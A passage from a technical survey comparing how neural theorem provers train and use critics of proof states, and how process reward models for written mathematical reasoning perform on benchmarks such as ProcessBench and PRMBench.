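GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020, used the simplest target. As Lample and colleagues describe it, a goal counted as 1 if the search had proved it and 0 otherwise. Goals that counted as 0 included those where Lean had rejected every tactic and those the search had not finished.

HyperTree Proof Search separates these cases. It labels proved goals 1 and invalid goals 0, but it labels an unresolved goal that the search has visited often enough with the search's own estimate, which is the average Q of the goal's best tactic. Suppose the budget in the example had run out after round 2, when the starting goal was two tactics from a complete proof. GPT-f's target would label that goal 0, while the search's estimate would be 0.6. Because this estimate is based partly on the critic's own earlier scores, the new information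 in it comes from goals further down the tree that the search has proved or found invalid.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this kind of prover famous. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* that it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the competition's hardest, after days of computation. Its critic predicts an expected return, and longer proofs earn less. In Kripner and Straka's prover, whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, a complete proof earns −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, and the critic predicts the negative of the remaining depth.

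Depth is the length of the longest branch. The example proof uses four tactics but has a depth of three, because `exact hr` sits on a separate, shorter branch. Splitting a goal into three easy parts therefore adds no more depth than leaving one easy part. Under the product rule, three parts valued at 0.9 each would have a combined value of only 0.73. Depth also measures distance rather than the chance of success.

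NanoProof's critic spreads its prediction over 64 bins, one for each depth from 1 to 64, and the program takes the weighted average. Hubert and colleagues also list 64 bins for AlphaProof in their supplement. Because one network serves as both policy and critic, they weight the critic's training loss at a thousandth of the policy's.

*LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the number of steps left in a proof and is designed for people writing Lean proofs as well as for automatic search. The researchers ran an existing prover, kept the shortest proof it found for each theorem, and labelled each state with the number of tactics remaining. The starting state in the example would be labelled 4.

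A critic can also learn to rank states from comparisons, without numerical labels. In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of pairs from successful proofs. The first kind ranks a state nearer the end of the proof above an earlier one. The second ranks a state on the successful path above states that other tactics produced from the same preceding state but that did not lead to a proof. A long proof yields many pairs to train on.

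This table applies the targets to three cases from the example.

| Target | Start, proof found | Start, budget gone after round 2 | Dead end `p` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved or not (GPT-f) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search estimate (HyperTree Proof Search) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Negative depth (NanoProof) | −3 | No label | No label |
| Remaining steps (LeanProgress) | 4 | No label | No label |
| Comparison (InternLM2.5-StepProver) | Below every later state | No label | Below its sibling `q` |

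Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, rank whole failed proofs instead of proof states, with each proof read alongside Lean's error messages. In a chain of repairs that ended in a valid proof, later attempts rank above earlier ones. Starting from scratch ranks above any failed attempt that no later repair turned into a valid proof.

### Testing the targets against each other

Lample and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. In two environments, they trained versions of their prover with the search estimate as the critic's target, with GPT-f's solved-or-not target, and with no critic. Metamath is a proof language whose only rule is substitution, and they tested the provers there on 1,000 validation and 1,000 test theorems. Equations is a simple system they built for proving identities such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x), and they tested the provers there on 160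 identities. The last column shows a version that used the search estimate with fixed search settings, while the other versions drew these settings at random for each attempt.

| Theorems proved (%) | Search estimate | No critic | Solved or not | Search estimate, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | 68.6 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Metamath, test | 57.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
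| Equations | 78.1 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 73.8 |

The Metamath figures count theorems proved in at least one of eight searches. The Equations figures count identities proved at least once during training.

A critic with the search-derived target improved results by 5.2 points on the Metamath test theorems and 12.5 points on Equations. A critic with the solved-or-not target did as well on the Metamath test theorems but 15 points worse on Equations, where it did worse than the version with no critic.

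Lample and colleagues conclude that labeling every unresolved goal zero is too pessimistic. Suppose the searches encounter 100 similar goals, all provable, and prove 20 before the budget runs out. The average label is 0.2, so the critic learns to predict 0.2, the rate at which past searches proved such goals, even though all of them have proofs. The product rule compounds the error, because a tactic that creates three of these goals scores 0.2³ = 0.008. The next search avoids that tactic, so the goals stay unresolved and add more zeros to the critic's training data.

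The version with no critic was a stronger baseline than its name suggests. It gave every unresolved goal a value of 0.5, so a partial proof with k open goals scored 0.5ᵏ. This crude but sensible rule favors partial proofs with fewer open goals. A proof with three open goals scores 0.125, a much milder penalty than 0.008.

The damage may have appeared only in Equations because the prover started out much weaker there, though Lample and colleagues did not test this explanation. The prover had learned from randomly generated theorems much simpler than the identities, and without further training it never proved more than 36% of the identities, however many attempts it made. Most of the goals in its early searches would therefore have gone unfinished and counted as zero. On Metamath, the prover could already prove 61% of the validation theorems in eight attempts at the start.

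The most famous part of the result, that a bad target was worse than none, is also the weakest, because it rests on a difference of four identities out of 160 (105, or 65.6%, against 101, or 63.1%). The difference between the two targets is 24 identities, which is less likely to be due to chance.

### What critics have added to a search

Wu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory used a critic in InternLM2.5-StepProver because their searches rarely found deep proofs. They had been using best-first search, which always expands the open state with the highest score, in this case the average log-probability that the policy gave to the tactics leading there. The proofs it found during training averaged 1.66 lines, while those from critic-guided search averaged 4.44. They counted only the shortest proof of each problem, so padding does not explain the difference. But each average covers only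 the problems that method solved, so the comparison does not show how the two searches would do on the same theorems.

The results on MiniF2F are more direct. With 256 passes of best-first search, the prover solved 59.4% of the 244 test problems. When the critic guided half of the 256 passes, it solved 65.9%, or about 16 more problems. Going from 64 to 256 passes of best-first search alone had raised the result by only 0.2 points, so more of the same search would probably not have found those extra proofs.

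The critic may not account for all of the improvement, however. Two methods that make different mistakes often solve more problems together than either would with twice the attempts, and Wu and colleagues do not report a run in which the critic guided every pass. They also used the critic to choose which theorems to attempt, keeping the half of the unproved statements that it rated most solvable. This choice matters because 98.5% of the more than 21,000 CPU days spent on their training problems went to statements that the system never proved or disproved.

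LeanProgress gives a cleaner comparison, because only the ordering of states changes. The search ranks each state s by

C(s) = α · N(s) + (1 − α) · P(s)

where N(s) is higher when the critic predicts fewer remaining steps, P(s) is the log-probability of the tactics so far, and α sets the critic's weight. George and colleagues tested it on theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library.

| Weight of the critic (α) | Theorems proved (%) |
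|---|---|
| 0 (policy only) | 41.4 |
| 0.2 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.5 |
| 1 (critic only) | 18.5 |

The gain of 3.8 points is well outside the variation of about 0.6 points between their three runs. But the critic alone ranked states far worse than the policy did. The policy's probabilities already contain much information about which branches are worth following, and the critic is useful only for what it adds to that.

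BFS-Prover, a 2025 system built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, solved 72.95% of the MiniF2F test using best-first search with no learned critic. According to Kripner and Straka, its developers argued that simple best-first search with a large pretrained policy can outperform the more elaborate tree search used by AlphaProof and similar systems. BFS-Prover's successor reached 86.1% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

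These scores show that a prover can get good results without a critic. We can't tell from them whether adding a critic would have helped, because BFS-Prover differs from the systems with critics in its policy, training and budget. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether the argument also applies to provers that split goals and train a critic. The controlled comparisons that favour critics used small policies, with about 600 million parameters in HyperTree Proof Search and fewer in the LeanProgress tests. Critics may have helped by correcting the weaknesses of these policies, so they may add little to a stronger policy.

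### States that never reach the training data

Another likely cause of LeanProgress's critic-only result is that its training data came entirely from successful proofs. In the example's dead end, `left` has turned `p ∨ q` into the bare goal `p`. In successful proofs, a single short goal usually means the proof is almost finished. A critic trained only on such proofs could therefore predict one remaining step, and a search that followed this prediction would go straight to the dead end. The policy provides some protection, because a model trained on real proofs seldom picks `left` when the only available fact is `q`.

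LeanProgress's accuracy figures don't measure this weakness, because the test states also came from successful proofs. The critic predicted the exact number of remaining steps 75.8% of the time when given the proof state and the earlier tactics, but only 62.5% of the time without those tactics. What Lean will accept next depends on the current state, not on how the prover got there. The earlier tactics still help because the label counts the steps in a proof that one particular prover found, and they give clues to how that prover would continue. In practice, the number of remaining steps therefore depends on the prover, as value does.

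NanoProof also shortens its successful proofs before training on them. It tries deleting each tactic in turn, reruns the rest in Lean, and keeps the shorter version if it still works. This simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. In one case, the prover used 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), most of them rewriting terms back and forth. Deleting the unnecessary tactics left three, and only that version became training data.

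Simplification makes the labels more accurate, because the starting state now counts as three steps from the end instead of 30. But it also removes most of the states along the long route from the training data. During a search, the critic will have to score many states like these, which are still provable but complicated by needless rewriting, without having learned from any. It also learns nothing from failed searches, because the program stores only successes. A separate filter discards tactics that lead back to an earlier goal on the same path. In one typical run, these were 18% of the tactics Lean had accepted.

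Kripner and Straka did not test how any of this affected the critic. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test with far less computation than earlier provers of its kind, but the only component they tested by removing it was a method for making the proposed tactics more varied. Hubert and colleagues' supplement also does not isolate the critic's contribution. It shows that AlphaProof's success rate on number theory problems from past olympiads rose from 38.6% to 61.3% when the search had 12 hours of processor time per problem instead of two minutes.

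A prover can filter the data for its policy without withholding useful data from its critic. Lample and colleagues proved 78.1% of the Equations identities when they trained the policy on only the shortest proof of each solved goal, compared with 40.6% when they used all the proofs the search had found. But they trained the critic on proved, invalid and frequently visited goals from every search, including searches that failed. InternLM2.5-StepProver's sibling pairs also include unsuccessful states, but only those one tactic away from a successful path. Some of these siblings may be provable, since the search may just have finished the other branch first. If so, ranking them a little below the states on the successful path is a smaller mistake than labelling them 0.

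A proof of a goal's negation is the surest evidence that the goal is hopeless. AlphaProof spent half of its training attempts trying to disprove statements, and Wu and colleagues' system disproved 3,195 statements. Both used disproofs to avoid wasting effort on false statements. Disproofs could in principle also give a critic examples of goals that are certain to be dead ends, though most goals that a search abandons are merely unfinished.

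A theorem by Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, indicates how much the missing states could matter. It covers a simple prover that always takes the tactic with the highest estimated chance of success and never goes back. In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees that

chance of a proof ≥ best possible chance − 2 · L · ε

where L is the average number of tactics the prover tries before it finishes or runs out of budget, and ε is the largest error in the estimates. With L = 10 and ε = 0.01, errors cost at most 20 percentage points. With L = 50, the possible loss reaches 100 points and the guarantee is empty, so long proofs demand a very accurate critic. The guarantee also holds only while the prover stays among states that its training data covers, and only if a best tactic is always among the options considered. Sonoda and colleagues say that it no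 longer applies once a prover leaves that region. For a critic trained on tidied successes, an ordinary wrong turn may be enough to do so.

Developers also have few ways to measure a critic's quality. Wu and colleagues list the lack of a stable measure as a limitation of their work and say it made their critic hard to improve. The number of theorems a prover solves depends on the policy, the search and the critic together.

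### Provers that write whole proofs

The strongest provers of 2026 are large language models that write long proofs and revise them using the checker's feedback. Learning a critic of proof states is one of several approaches, and no longer the leading one. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover, one of these large models, solved 99.6% of the MiniF2F test, nearly twice the result of their own system, NanoProof. They built NanoProof partly because they consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large models given equal computation.

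Some newer systems still use critics to choose between attempts. In *Compile to Compress*, a language model writes a complete proof and reads Lean's error messages, and the critic then decides whether the model repairs an earlier attempt or starts again. Li and colleagues tested this on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from a university competition, with 256 attempts per problem. Their larger model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 41 problems before it was trained to make repairs. After that training, it solved 104 when it chose at random what to work on and 110 when the critic chose. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 63 either way. For the smaller model, the critic raised the number solved with 256 attempts from 21 to 25.

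Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to use Lean's messages. The critic accounted for six more solved problems and used less than 0.1% of the running time. Li and colleagues also list higher scores from two systems with much greater resources. Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581 problems, and Aleph had solved 668 on a slightly larger version of the benchmark.

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model, with no special training as a critic, to estimate how likely a partial proof is to succeed within a few steps. The system first generates five complete proofs. If all five fail, it keeps the opening steps that Lean accepted and searches from there. This raised the share of MiniF2F test problems solved from 71.7% to 86.9% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 writing the proofs, and from 61.1% to 82.8% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

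Acharya and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that continuing the search beyond its first round added 8 to 13 proved theorems, while Lean's error messages added 4 or 5. The critic mainly made the search more efficient. Before the search begins, it estimates which theorems are worth a full budget, and giving the others less reduced the resources used in searching by 21% to 29%.

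## Which lessons carry over from formal proofs to written reasoning

Critics help theorem provers, which suggests that step critics should help with written reasoning too. Like a formal proof, written reasoning is a sequence of steps towards an end that someone can check.

The first premise is true only under certain conditions. The controlled comparisons that favoured critics used small policies, and critics could do badly if they were trained on a poor target or ranked states without using the policy's own probabilities.

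The second premise is weaker, because Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, but checking a final answer requires knowing the right one. Developers know the answers to their training problems, while someone who asks a model a new question usually doesn't know the answer. Hubert and colleagues describe the alternative as comparing written steps with a reference proof, using systems that nobody can fully trust. A right answer is also weak evidence that the steps before it are correct, since Alibaba's Qwen team found wrong steps in a substantial share of solutions that reached the right answer.

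The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that critics help provers for reasons that apply to prose too. Four differences between formal proofs and prose count against that premise.

### A certificate for every move

Lean rejects illegal moves before a prover's critic has to score the result, but no checker does the same for sentences.

*LeanPRM* uses Lean's checks on formal proofs to help label proofs written in prose. A language model writes each step in both prose and Lean, and the method's weak point is how well the two versions match. The researchers had another model check 99 of the proofs for errors without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Acceptance by Lean was therefore much better evidence about the prose than rejection was.

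Many steps were rejected for problems only in their Lean version, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction. The auditing model judged 103 of 120 such steps sound, and the researchers removed the proofs that failed this way. But the model also judged 26 of 60 steps sound in the two most common classes of supposed mathematical error, and the researchers left those classes in the data.

Training on the remaining labels still raised the share of held-out proofs in which a 4-billion-parameter critic labelled every step correctly, from 48.2% to 74.7%. The trained critic also beat one trained the same way on PRM800K in four of five tests. The researchers can't yet say how much of these gains came from Lean's labels and how much from practice on proofs.

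### Backtracking in a tree and in a text

A Lean proof state contains everything that matters for the rest of the proof and nothing about failed attempts. If a search tries `left` on the goal `p ∨ q` and then backtracks, the critic receives the same goal as before.

A language model can't remove a failed step within a single chain of thought. When the writer of the 17 solution rejected t = 4, the line proposing it stayed in the prefix. The critic has to score the mistaken step, the sentence that withdraws it and everything that follows. A critic that reads only proof states never has to score such text, so its success in a prover isn't evidence that critics score written backtracking fairly.

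Earlier mistakes in the text can also make the policy perform worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Each turn required only the list, the last total and the new word. They then altered the history to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong, and counted each new addition as correct if it followed from the last total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Recent models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

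### What a bad score costs

In a prover, an inaccurate score sends the search to the wrong goal. The search may run out of compute before it finds a proof, but Lean won't accept an invalid one. In best-of-N on written solutions, the critic is often the last check, so if it scores a wrong solution highest, the user receives that solution.

*LeanPRM* tested critics on human-graded proofs of 30 olympiad problems. About 30% of the proofs were correct, but the critic trained on PRM800K accepted about 79%. When it chose among 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice. The critic trained on Lean's labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, so nearly two-thirds of its picks were wrong. In formal proving, an equally poor critic would have lengthened the search, but Lean would have rejected every wrong proof.

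### Why a finished proof can omit its failures

Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how the prover found it. According to Lean's language reference, tactics construct a proof term, a complete formal argument that Lean's kernel and independent programs can check. A faulty tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message.

A proof script can even contain a failed attempt:

```
example (p q : Prop) (hq : q) : p ∨ q := by
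  first
  | (left; exact hq)
  | (right; exact hq)
```

The Lean command `first` tries each alternative in turn until one succeeds. The alternative with `left` fails because `hq` proves q, not p, so only the one with `right` contributes to the proof term. Deleting the failed line would leave the theorem just as well supported. This is also true of the unnecessary tactics that NanoProof deletes from its finished proofs.

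The omission is harmless because the proof's validity depends only on the steps it contains, and nobody reads a Lean proof as a history of the search. People often do read a chain of thought as a history of how the model reached its answer, so hidden backtracking is a worry in written reasoning. If the failed trial of 3 were removed from the 17 solution, the argument would still be sound, but it would no longer accurately show how the model reached the answer.

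When reasoning is not deductive, leaving out attempts can undermine the conclusion. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Reporting only the significant results would be misleading even if every statement about them were true.

### Rewarding tactics with Lean's verdicts

Lean can also supply step rewards without a learned critic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) did this with 7-billion-parameter models that write a whole proof in one pass. Like a model writing a chain of thought, these models can't delete what they have written.

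The model writes four proofs of each theorem. Every tactic in a valid proof receives a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error receive −0.05, while the tactic with the error and all later ones receive −0.10. The program subtracts the share of the four proofs that succeeded from each reward, which penalizes failure more on easy theorems. It adds the result to the ordinary outcome signal at the first token of each tactic, which is usually part of the tactic's name. The outcome signal depends on how the four proofs compare with one another, so when all four fail it is zero and only the tactic rewards provide feedback.

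Suppose the model writes this failed proof of the earlier theorem, `(p ∨ q) ∧ r`:

```
  constructor
  · left
    exact hq
  · exact hr
```

| Tactic | Lean's verdict | Reward | What the tactic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| `constructor` | Accepted | −0.05 | Split the goal correctly |
| `left` | Accepted | −0.05 | Made the first part unprovable |
| `exact hq` | Error | −0.10 | Failed because of `left` |
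| `exact hr` | Accepted | −0.10 | Proved the second part |

The tactic that ruined the proof gets the milder penalty, while a correct proof of the second part gets the full penalty. Kim and Yun report a real case of misplaced blame on a 2019 olympiad problem about a function on the integers. Their model substituted nine pairs of values into the given equation, then called a linear arithmetic tactic that couldn't handle the goal. Only that call received the full penalty, although the whole approach was unproductive.

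The penalty for later tactics rests on the assumption that, after the first error, "the proof can no longer be repaired". This is correct for a model that writes the proof once without revising it, because Lean rejects a file with an unhandled error whatever lines follow. The prefix therefore has a value of exactly 0 under that policy. Kim and Yun also sketch an idealized value that rises with every error-free tactic, though they offer it as an interpretation, not a guarantee. The tactic `left` is a counterexample, since it can remove any chance of success without causing an error.

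The next table shows the results for STP-Lean, one of the paper's two models, as the share of problems with at least one valid proof in 64 attempts. ProofNet is a set of university-level problems.

| Further training | MiniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Both, without the first-error rule | 58.2 | 18.3 |

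Adding tactic rewards to the outcome reward gained 1.3 points on MiniF2F, or about three problems, and nothing on ProofNet. The other model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.4 and 0.9 points. Dropping the first-error rule lost only two or three problems on MiniF2F. Kim and Yun say this hurts significantly, but the standard deviations in the table's results run from 0.2 to 0.8 points. Step feedback from a perfect judge of legality helped a little, and only alongside the outcome reward. Kim and Yun didn't compare it with a learned critic, and they leave open how to design such rewards for long written reasoning.

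### Errors that a writer can repair

The first-error assumption holds for a finished Lean file but not for proving in general. A tree search discards a tactic that fails. In a chain of thought, the mistake stays in the text, but the model can retract it in a later line, much as Lean's `first` tries another tactic when one fails.

Some critics of prose, including those of Jia and colleagues and *LeanPRM*, still treat every step after the first error as wrong. The standard score for PRMBench, a test of step critics, counts only the erroneous steps as wrong. *LeanPRM* had to replace that score because it would have penalized the paper's critics for flagging every later step as instructed.

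In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) trace the assumption to models that wrote short solutions and rarely corrected themselves. For longer reasoning, they propose labelling a step that follows a mistake as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

Models that reason at length often recover from a wrong step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine such models, added a wrong step at one of five points, and had the same model continue from there eight times. On nearly every problem, most models reached the right answer in a majority of the continuations. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy with up to five wrong steps in one chain. On maths problems, recovery made the text 9% to 32% longer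 for eight of the models and almost five times as long for the ninth.

These tests were easy, because all nine models could already solve every problem and another model had written the mistakes. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models' own mistakes on harder problems. They classified 89% of 484 failed solutions as containing an early wrong commitment that the model never undid. That sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often models recover. Their second test, which is more informative, restarted a 20-billion-parameter model from different points. The model reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when it restarted from just before the commitment, but only 6.7% of the time from later points, mostly where it had tried to check or repair its work. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports a gap of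 about 20 points for a 14-billion-parameter model that had to continue from a short, flawed opening.

The value of a prefix that contains an error can therefore be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on the mistake, the problem and the writer, and a label that stays "wrong" after the first error can't represent that range. von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's disrupted reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% of the problems when it continued its own text, while a 32-billion-parameter model recovered on 97% when it continued the smaller model's text.

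### What does transfer

HyperTree Proof Search did better on Equations when it gave unresolved goals an estimate between 0 and 1 instead of treating them as failures. Chen and colleagues use a similar target for prose. They ran 36 continuations from points after each mistake and recorded the share that succeeded. They trained a small model to read unfinished reasoning and predict both that share and the location of the mistake. If the predicted share is at least 0.6, the program lets the reasoning continue. Otherwise it cuts the text back to just before the predicted mistake and restarts from there, and it can add more randomness if the predicted share is 0.1 or lower.

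This moves backtracking from the text into a search, as in a prover. Compared with the average of four ordinary attempts, it raised accuracy across five sets of problems from 64.5% to 69.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model, but accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for a 120-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model gains little from restarts, while a misplaced cut can disrupt reasoning that was nearly right. Soft targets suit only critics that predict success, not those meant to judge whether a step is correct.

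Provers also don't let the critic decide whether a finished proof is correct. Kripner and Straka, for example, export every proof as standalone Lean code and verify it separately. Written reasoning can also be checked without the critic when a known answer, a set of software tests or a formal proof can verify the result. Without such a check, letting the critic that guided the search also approve the result is risky, because the search favours text whose flaws that critic misses. Using a second critic reduces this risk only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

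## How often step critics are wrong, and what happens when models optimize against them

The more often critics are wrong, the less we can rely on one, or on a second critic that checks the first. A critic can be reliable in four senses. Error finding means locating the first wrong step in a solution. Ranking means scoring better candidates above worse ones. Calibration means that scores match success rates, so about 70% of prefixes scored 0.7 go on to succeed. Robustness means that scores stay accurate when a search or training run optimizes text for high scores.

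A critic can rank prefixes correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a policy finishes one prefix correctly in 50% of its attempts and another in 30%, and a critic scores them 0.9 and 0.7. Guided decoding would keep the right prefix, but both scores are 0.4 too high. This matters when a program uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make. Two attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time if the true success rate were 0.9, but only 75% of the time if it were 0.5. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading critics often overestimate the chance of success, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) describes the same problem. The correction proposed in the 2026 paper substantially improved calibration for critics that already ranked well.

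### ProcessBench and the first error

The standard test of error finding is *ProcessBench* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level training in maths marked the earliest wrong step or declared the solution sound, and three of them had to agree. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, including any on which three annotators still hadn't agreed after five had tried. People find the task hard too. Even among the solutions the team kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

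According to the annotations, solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step 3.5% of the time on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Identifying a wrong step from a critic's scores requires a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, for example, takes the first step scored below 0.5 as the error. The benchmark's F1 score then combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results for a critic that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. On grade-school problems, the critic approved 95.3% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 53.1% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 68.2. On Omni-MATH, it approved 86.1% and located 29.8%, for an F1 of 44.3. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also reports that detecting errors is generally harder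 than recognizing correct solutions.

### PRMBench and its wider idea of a fault

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, test for more kinds of fault. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them so that each contained a fault of a chosen kind. They also added a small set of alternative correct solutions. The result is 6,216 cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct. The score is

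PRMScore = w₁ · F1(wrong steps) + w₂ · F1(right steps)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. F1 has its usual meaning here, which differs from ProcessBench's. For wrong steps, it is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the flagged steps are really wrong, and how many of the wrong steps the critic flags. Random guessing scores 50 and people score 83.8.

PRMBench counts redundant and circular steps as wrong, even when they contain no errors. A critic that approved the restatement of line 1 in the 17 problem would be marked down, although the restatement is true and harmless. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used critic from the Qwen team, scores 49.0 on redundancy, no better than guessing. This is arguably how a critic meant to judge correctness should behave.

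### Critics that write out their judgement

Most critics read a step and output a number. Some newer ones write an analysis and then a verdict, and the probability of the word "correct" can serve as the score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such critic, ThinkPRM. In one example, ThinkPRM checks a step which says that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block doesn't change the surface area. It writes that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, then marks the step correct.

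Simply asking a reasoning model to do this works less well. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. Some models ignored the given solution and solved the problem themselves, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. To fix this, the researchers had a reasoning model write many analyses of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 that were short enough and matched the human label on every step. Critics trained on these analyses, which cover about 8,000 step labels, beat conventional critics trained on about 712,000 labels by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench. The critics trained on analyses need more computation, since a typical analysis is 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

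GenPRM, another critic from 2025, also writes an analysis of each step. GPRM, by Zhang and colleagues, adds the critic's own verdicts on earlier steps and the steps that come after the one being judged to what the critic reads. The table gives scores from their comparison, except for the human score, which comes from Song and colleagues.

| Critic | ProcessBench (average F1) | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
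| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen critic trained on PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM, 14B | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| People | – | 83.8 |

Small specialized critics have improved a lot since 2024, but on ProcessBench the best of them still scores 12 points below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from that year. The November 2026 comparison has no results on these two tests for general-purpose models from after 2024, so it doesn't show how well today's strongest models find errors.

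The table's scores also overstate how well any critic that reads whole solutions, such as GPRM or the prompted models, would judge unfinished reasoning, which has no later steps to read. When Zhang and colleagues hid the later steps from a 4-billion-parameter GPRM, its ProcessBench score fell from 72.3 to 56.3. To use GPRM in guided decoding, they had the policy finish every candidate first, which took 71.7% more tokens.

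Scores for the same critic can also differ widely between papers. GenPRM-7B scores 67.4 on PRMBench in GPRM's table but 50.5, which is chance level, in a June 2026 paper. A difference of a point or two between critics' scores from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one critic is better.

### Finding errors and picking answers

Song and colleagues compared seven critics and found almost no relation between how well they found errors, as measured by PRMBench, and how well they chose among eight solutions to a problem (best-of-8 selection). Somers' D, which is 1 if two tests put every pair of critics in the same order and −1 if they always disagree, was −0.05. Math-Shepherd had the worst PRMBench score, 47.0, but picked right answers 74.3% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the best score, 65.5, and picked right answers 73.4% of the time.

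This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven critics scored between 72.7% and 75.1% on best-of-8, and chance could change their order. But it fits the Qwen team's earlier finding that critics with better labels for errors weren't better at picking answers. A critic can choose well by recognizing what successful solutions tend to look like, without locating the errors in the others.

Better error finding seems to help a little when choosing between answers. In GPRM's tests on six sets of maths problems, the 14-billion-parameter critic picked a right answer from eight attempts 51.0% of the time, compared with 48.0% for both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a majority vote. Picking a right answer whenever the eight attempts included one would have given 61.4%.

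### Wrong steps that score well

Critics can miss obvious errors. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Causal Reward Adjustment* where a step requires x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The critic scored the step 0.973, and the search went on to a wrong answer.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) argues that such false positives are systematic. It points to an imbalance in PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. Both figures can hold because a solution with many correct steps is still wrong if it contains one wrong step. When a critic can't tell whether a step is correct, it learns to predict the average label, here 0.731, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would approve every such step.

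They measured accuracy on right and wrong steps separately, using PRMBench. The last row is their own critic, PRISM.

| Critic | Right steps approved (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 50.5 |
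| PRISM | 87.3 | 52.9 | 68.0 |

The Qwen critic approved 69.3% of the wrong steps. By PRMBench's counts, more than a quarter of the wrong steps were only redundant or circular. Even if the critic approved all of those, it must have approved more than half of the rest.

Not every critic has this bias; GenPRM instead rejects almost half of the right steps. The imbalance also can't fully explain the bias. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned from rollout and judge labels, not from PRM800K. Agrawal and colleagues also trained it further with the usual loss on matched pairs of one right and one wrong step, but its false-positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%.

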